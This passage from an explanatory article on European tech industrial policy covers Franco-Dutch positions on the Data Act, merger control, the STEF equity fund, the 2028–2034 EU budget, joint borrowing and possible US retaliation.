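The large companies want changes to the rules themselves as well as less paperwork. In the spring letter, the heads of Ericsson and six other companies asked for rules that preserve their "contractual freedom" to create data spaces and protect intellectual property. They probably meant the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025 and requires manufacturers to let customers use and share the data that the machines collect. Siemens would like to settle access to the data by contract, but a small repair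 company may need a legal right to it to compete with Siemens. Simplifying a rule like this would take rights away from other companies.

The Dutch cabinet has promised to oppose weaker standards for competition, consumer protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. This could bring it into conflict with the coalition whose summit Jetten co-chaired. Its opposition may have little effect, since the EU had already moved to delay parts of the AI Act before the summit.

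The Dutch and the companies disagree most about merger control. Companies above certain sizes must notify the Commission before they merge. It first checks the deal for 25 working days and can then investigate for another 90 or so. If the merger would significantly reduce competition, the Commission can demand changes or forbid it. In 2019 it stopped Siemens from merging its train business with the French company Alstom. The French and German governments were outraged and called for new rules. The Dutch government instead wanted the EU to act against foreign companies with unfair subsidies, and the EU has had the power to do so since 2023.

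Von der Leyen said in August that the Commission was carrying out its first in-depth review of its approach to mergers in over twenty years, to give more weight to investment, innovation, resilience and global competition. The Commission can rewrite its guidelines without a vote, but all 27 governments would have to agree to change the legal test, so the Netherlands could block it.

Most of the eight companies are in different industries and have little reason to merge. Ericsson and Nokia are the exception because they compete directly in mobile networks. They would also benefit if telephone companies merged and had more money to invest, although telephone customers might then pay higher prices. The French economist Philippe Aghion, who won a Nobel Prize in 2025 for his work on innovation and growth, warned at Adopt AI that regulators should consider how mergers affect future innovation.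 His warning was mainly about large American companies, but it applies equally to large European ones.

### Shares, subsidies and the next EU budget

The September statement mentions a "possible future" European Strategic Technology Equity Fund (STEF). A fund like this buys shares in companies instead of giving them grants. The public gets a share of the profit if a company succeeds, and European shareholders can make a foreign takeover less likely. But the fund can lose everything it invests, and politicians may be tempted to keep supporting a famous company that is failing.

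STEF is probably what the Dutch cabinet calls the Commission's "equity mechanism" in its July assessment. Twenty years ago, a Dutch government would probably have rejected the idea outright, but this cabinet agreed that very large investments were hardly available in Europe, unlike elsewhere in the world. This is a problem Mistral has faced. The cabinet still wanted to see a detailed proposal, and said the mechanism should add to existing funds, attract private money and choose companies on merit.

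The EU budget for 2028–2034 is a much larger question. Von der Leyen wants more than €450 billion for the new European Competitiveness Fund and the Horizon Europe research programme combined, or about €64 billion a year. The Netherlands produces roughly 6 per cent of the EU's GDP, so a contribution proportional to its economy would be about €27 billion over the seven years. Not all of this would be new money, because Horizon Europe already exists.

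Dutch policy has changed least on EU funding. In 2025 the government called the Commission's proposed total budget of almost €2 trillion too high. The present cabinet refuses to commit to any amount for chips or the equity mechanism before the budget negotiations are over. Any EU money the chips law needed before 2028 would have to come from the current budget. Macron, by contrast, promised at Adopt AI to push for more European investment in shared budgets.

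The two countries also disagree on joint borrowing, in which the Commission sells bonds that all member states stand behind. France's public debt is more than 110 per cent of its GDP, so it has little room for subsidies of its own and would benefit from the EU's credit. Dutch debt is below 50 per cent of GDP, and the Netherlands can already borrow cheaply and would take on some of the risk for others.

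In 2020 the Dutch were among the strongest opponents of joint grants for pandemic recovery, but they eventually accepted a €750 billion recovery fund. In December 2025 they also backed €90 billion in joint borrowing for Ukraine. Two months later, Macron called for eurobonds to finance technology and defence. The September statement covers private savings, national support, the Competitiveness Fund and two equity funds, but not joint debt or the size of the next budget. The two governments probably could not agree on either.

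Private money could fill part of the gap. Europeans keep about €10 trillion in bank accounts, and von der Leyen estimated that better-connected capital markets could bring €470 billion in additional investment. Both governments support connecting these markets, partly because it costs their treasuries little. But savers use bank accounts because they are safe, and shares in a young AI company would still be risky under new rules.

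### Who might lose out

Established companies could shape the support they receive. The Dutch cabinet would like the Tech Creators Coalition to help identify, prioritise and support projects. The coalition's members know better than officials which technologies are ready for production, but they will favour projects that suit them.

Thirteen smaller companies, including the cloud provider OVHcloud and the email service Proton, also called for stronger protection and support shortly before the Commission presented its package, according to the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament. They therefore object more to being left out of industrial policy than to the policy itself. The 25 per cent target for small companies would help them, as would open-source software, which customers can take to another supplier. The Dutch cabinet supports open source partly because it does not want public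 bodies to replace dependence on an American company with equal dependence on a European one.

Member states with weak chip industries fear that the new chips law will not benefit them. A country that wants a strategic project may have to pay part of the cost, which Germany can do much more easily than Latvia. The Dutch cabinet recognises the problem and does not want participation to depend on national funding. But it also wants to choose projects on "excellence", which favours countries that already have strong companies and universities, such as the Netherlands. Projects must involve several countries, so companies in countries with weaker industries could at least join as suppliers.

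Control over the Competitiveness Fund raises a similar problem. In December 2025 industry ministers demanded more say over the fund, while the Commission wanted to keep its flexibility, according to Agence Europe's *European Competitiveness Fund*. Ministers may divide the money so that every country gets something, whereas the Commission can move faster but leaves smaller countries with less protection. France and the Netherlands have also spoken of cooperation among "willing countries", which would let them start without the others.

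The United States could retaliate against all of these measures. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the US government had ordered its diplomats to fight foreign plans for data sovereignty. Citing the Reuters report, the Dutch government told parliament that the EU must not change its rules under pressure from other countries. Yet on 24 June, three weeks after the Commission presented its package, the Netherlands joined the American-led Pax Silica partnership. Sjoerdsma, the minister who signed for the Dutch, said it would strengthen the country's trading position, according to the Dutch government's *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026). The cabinet wants both European alternatives and American partners, which will work only as long as the United States tolerates the alternatives.

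American retaliation would hit some of the companies that went to the Élysée. In December 2025 the US trade representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies if the EU did not change its digital rules. The list of possible targets included Mistral, SAP and Siemens.
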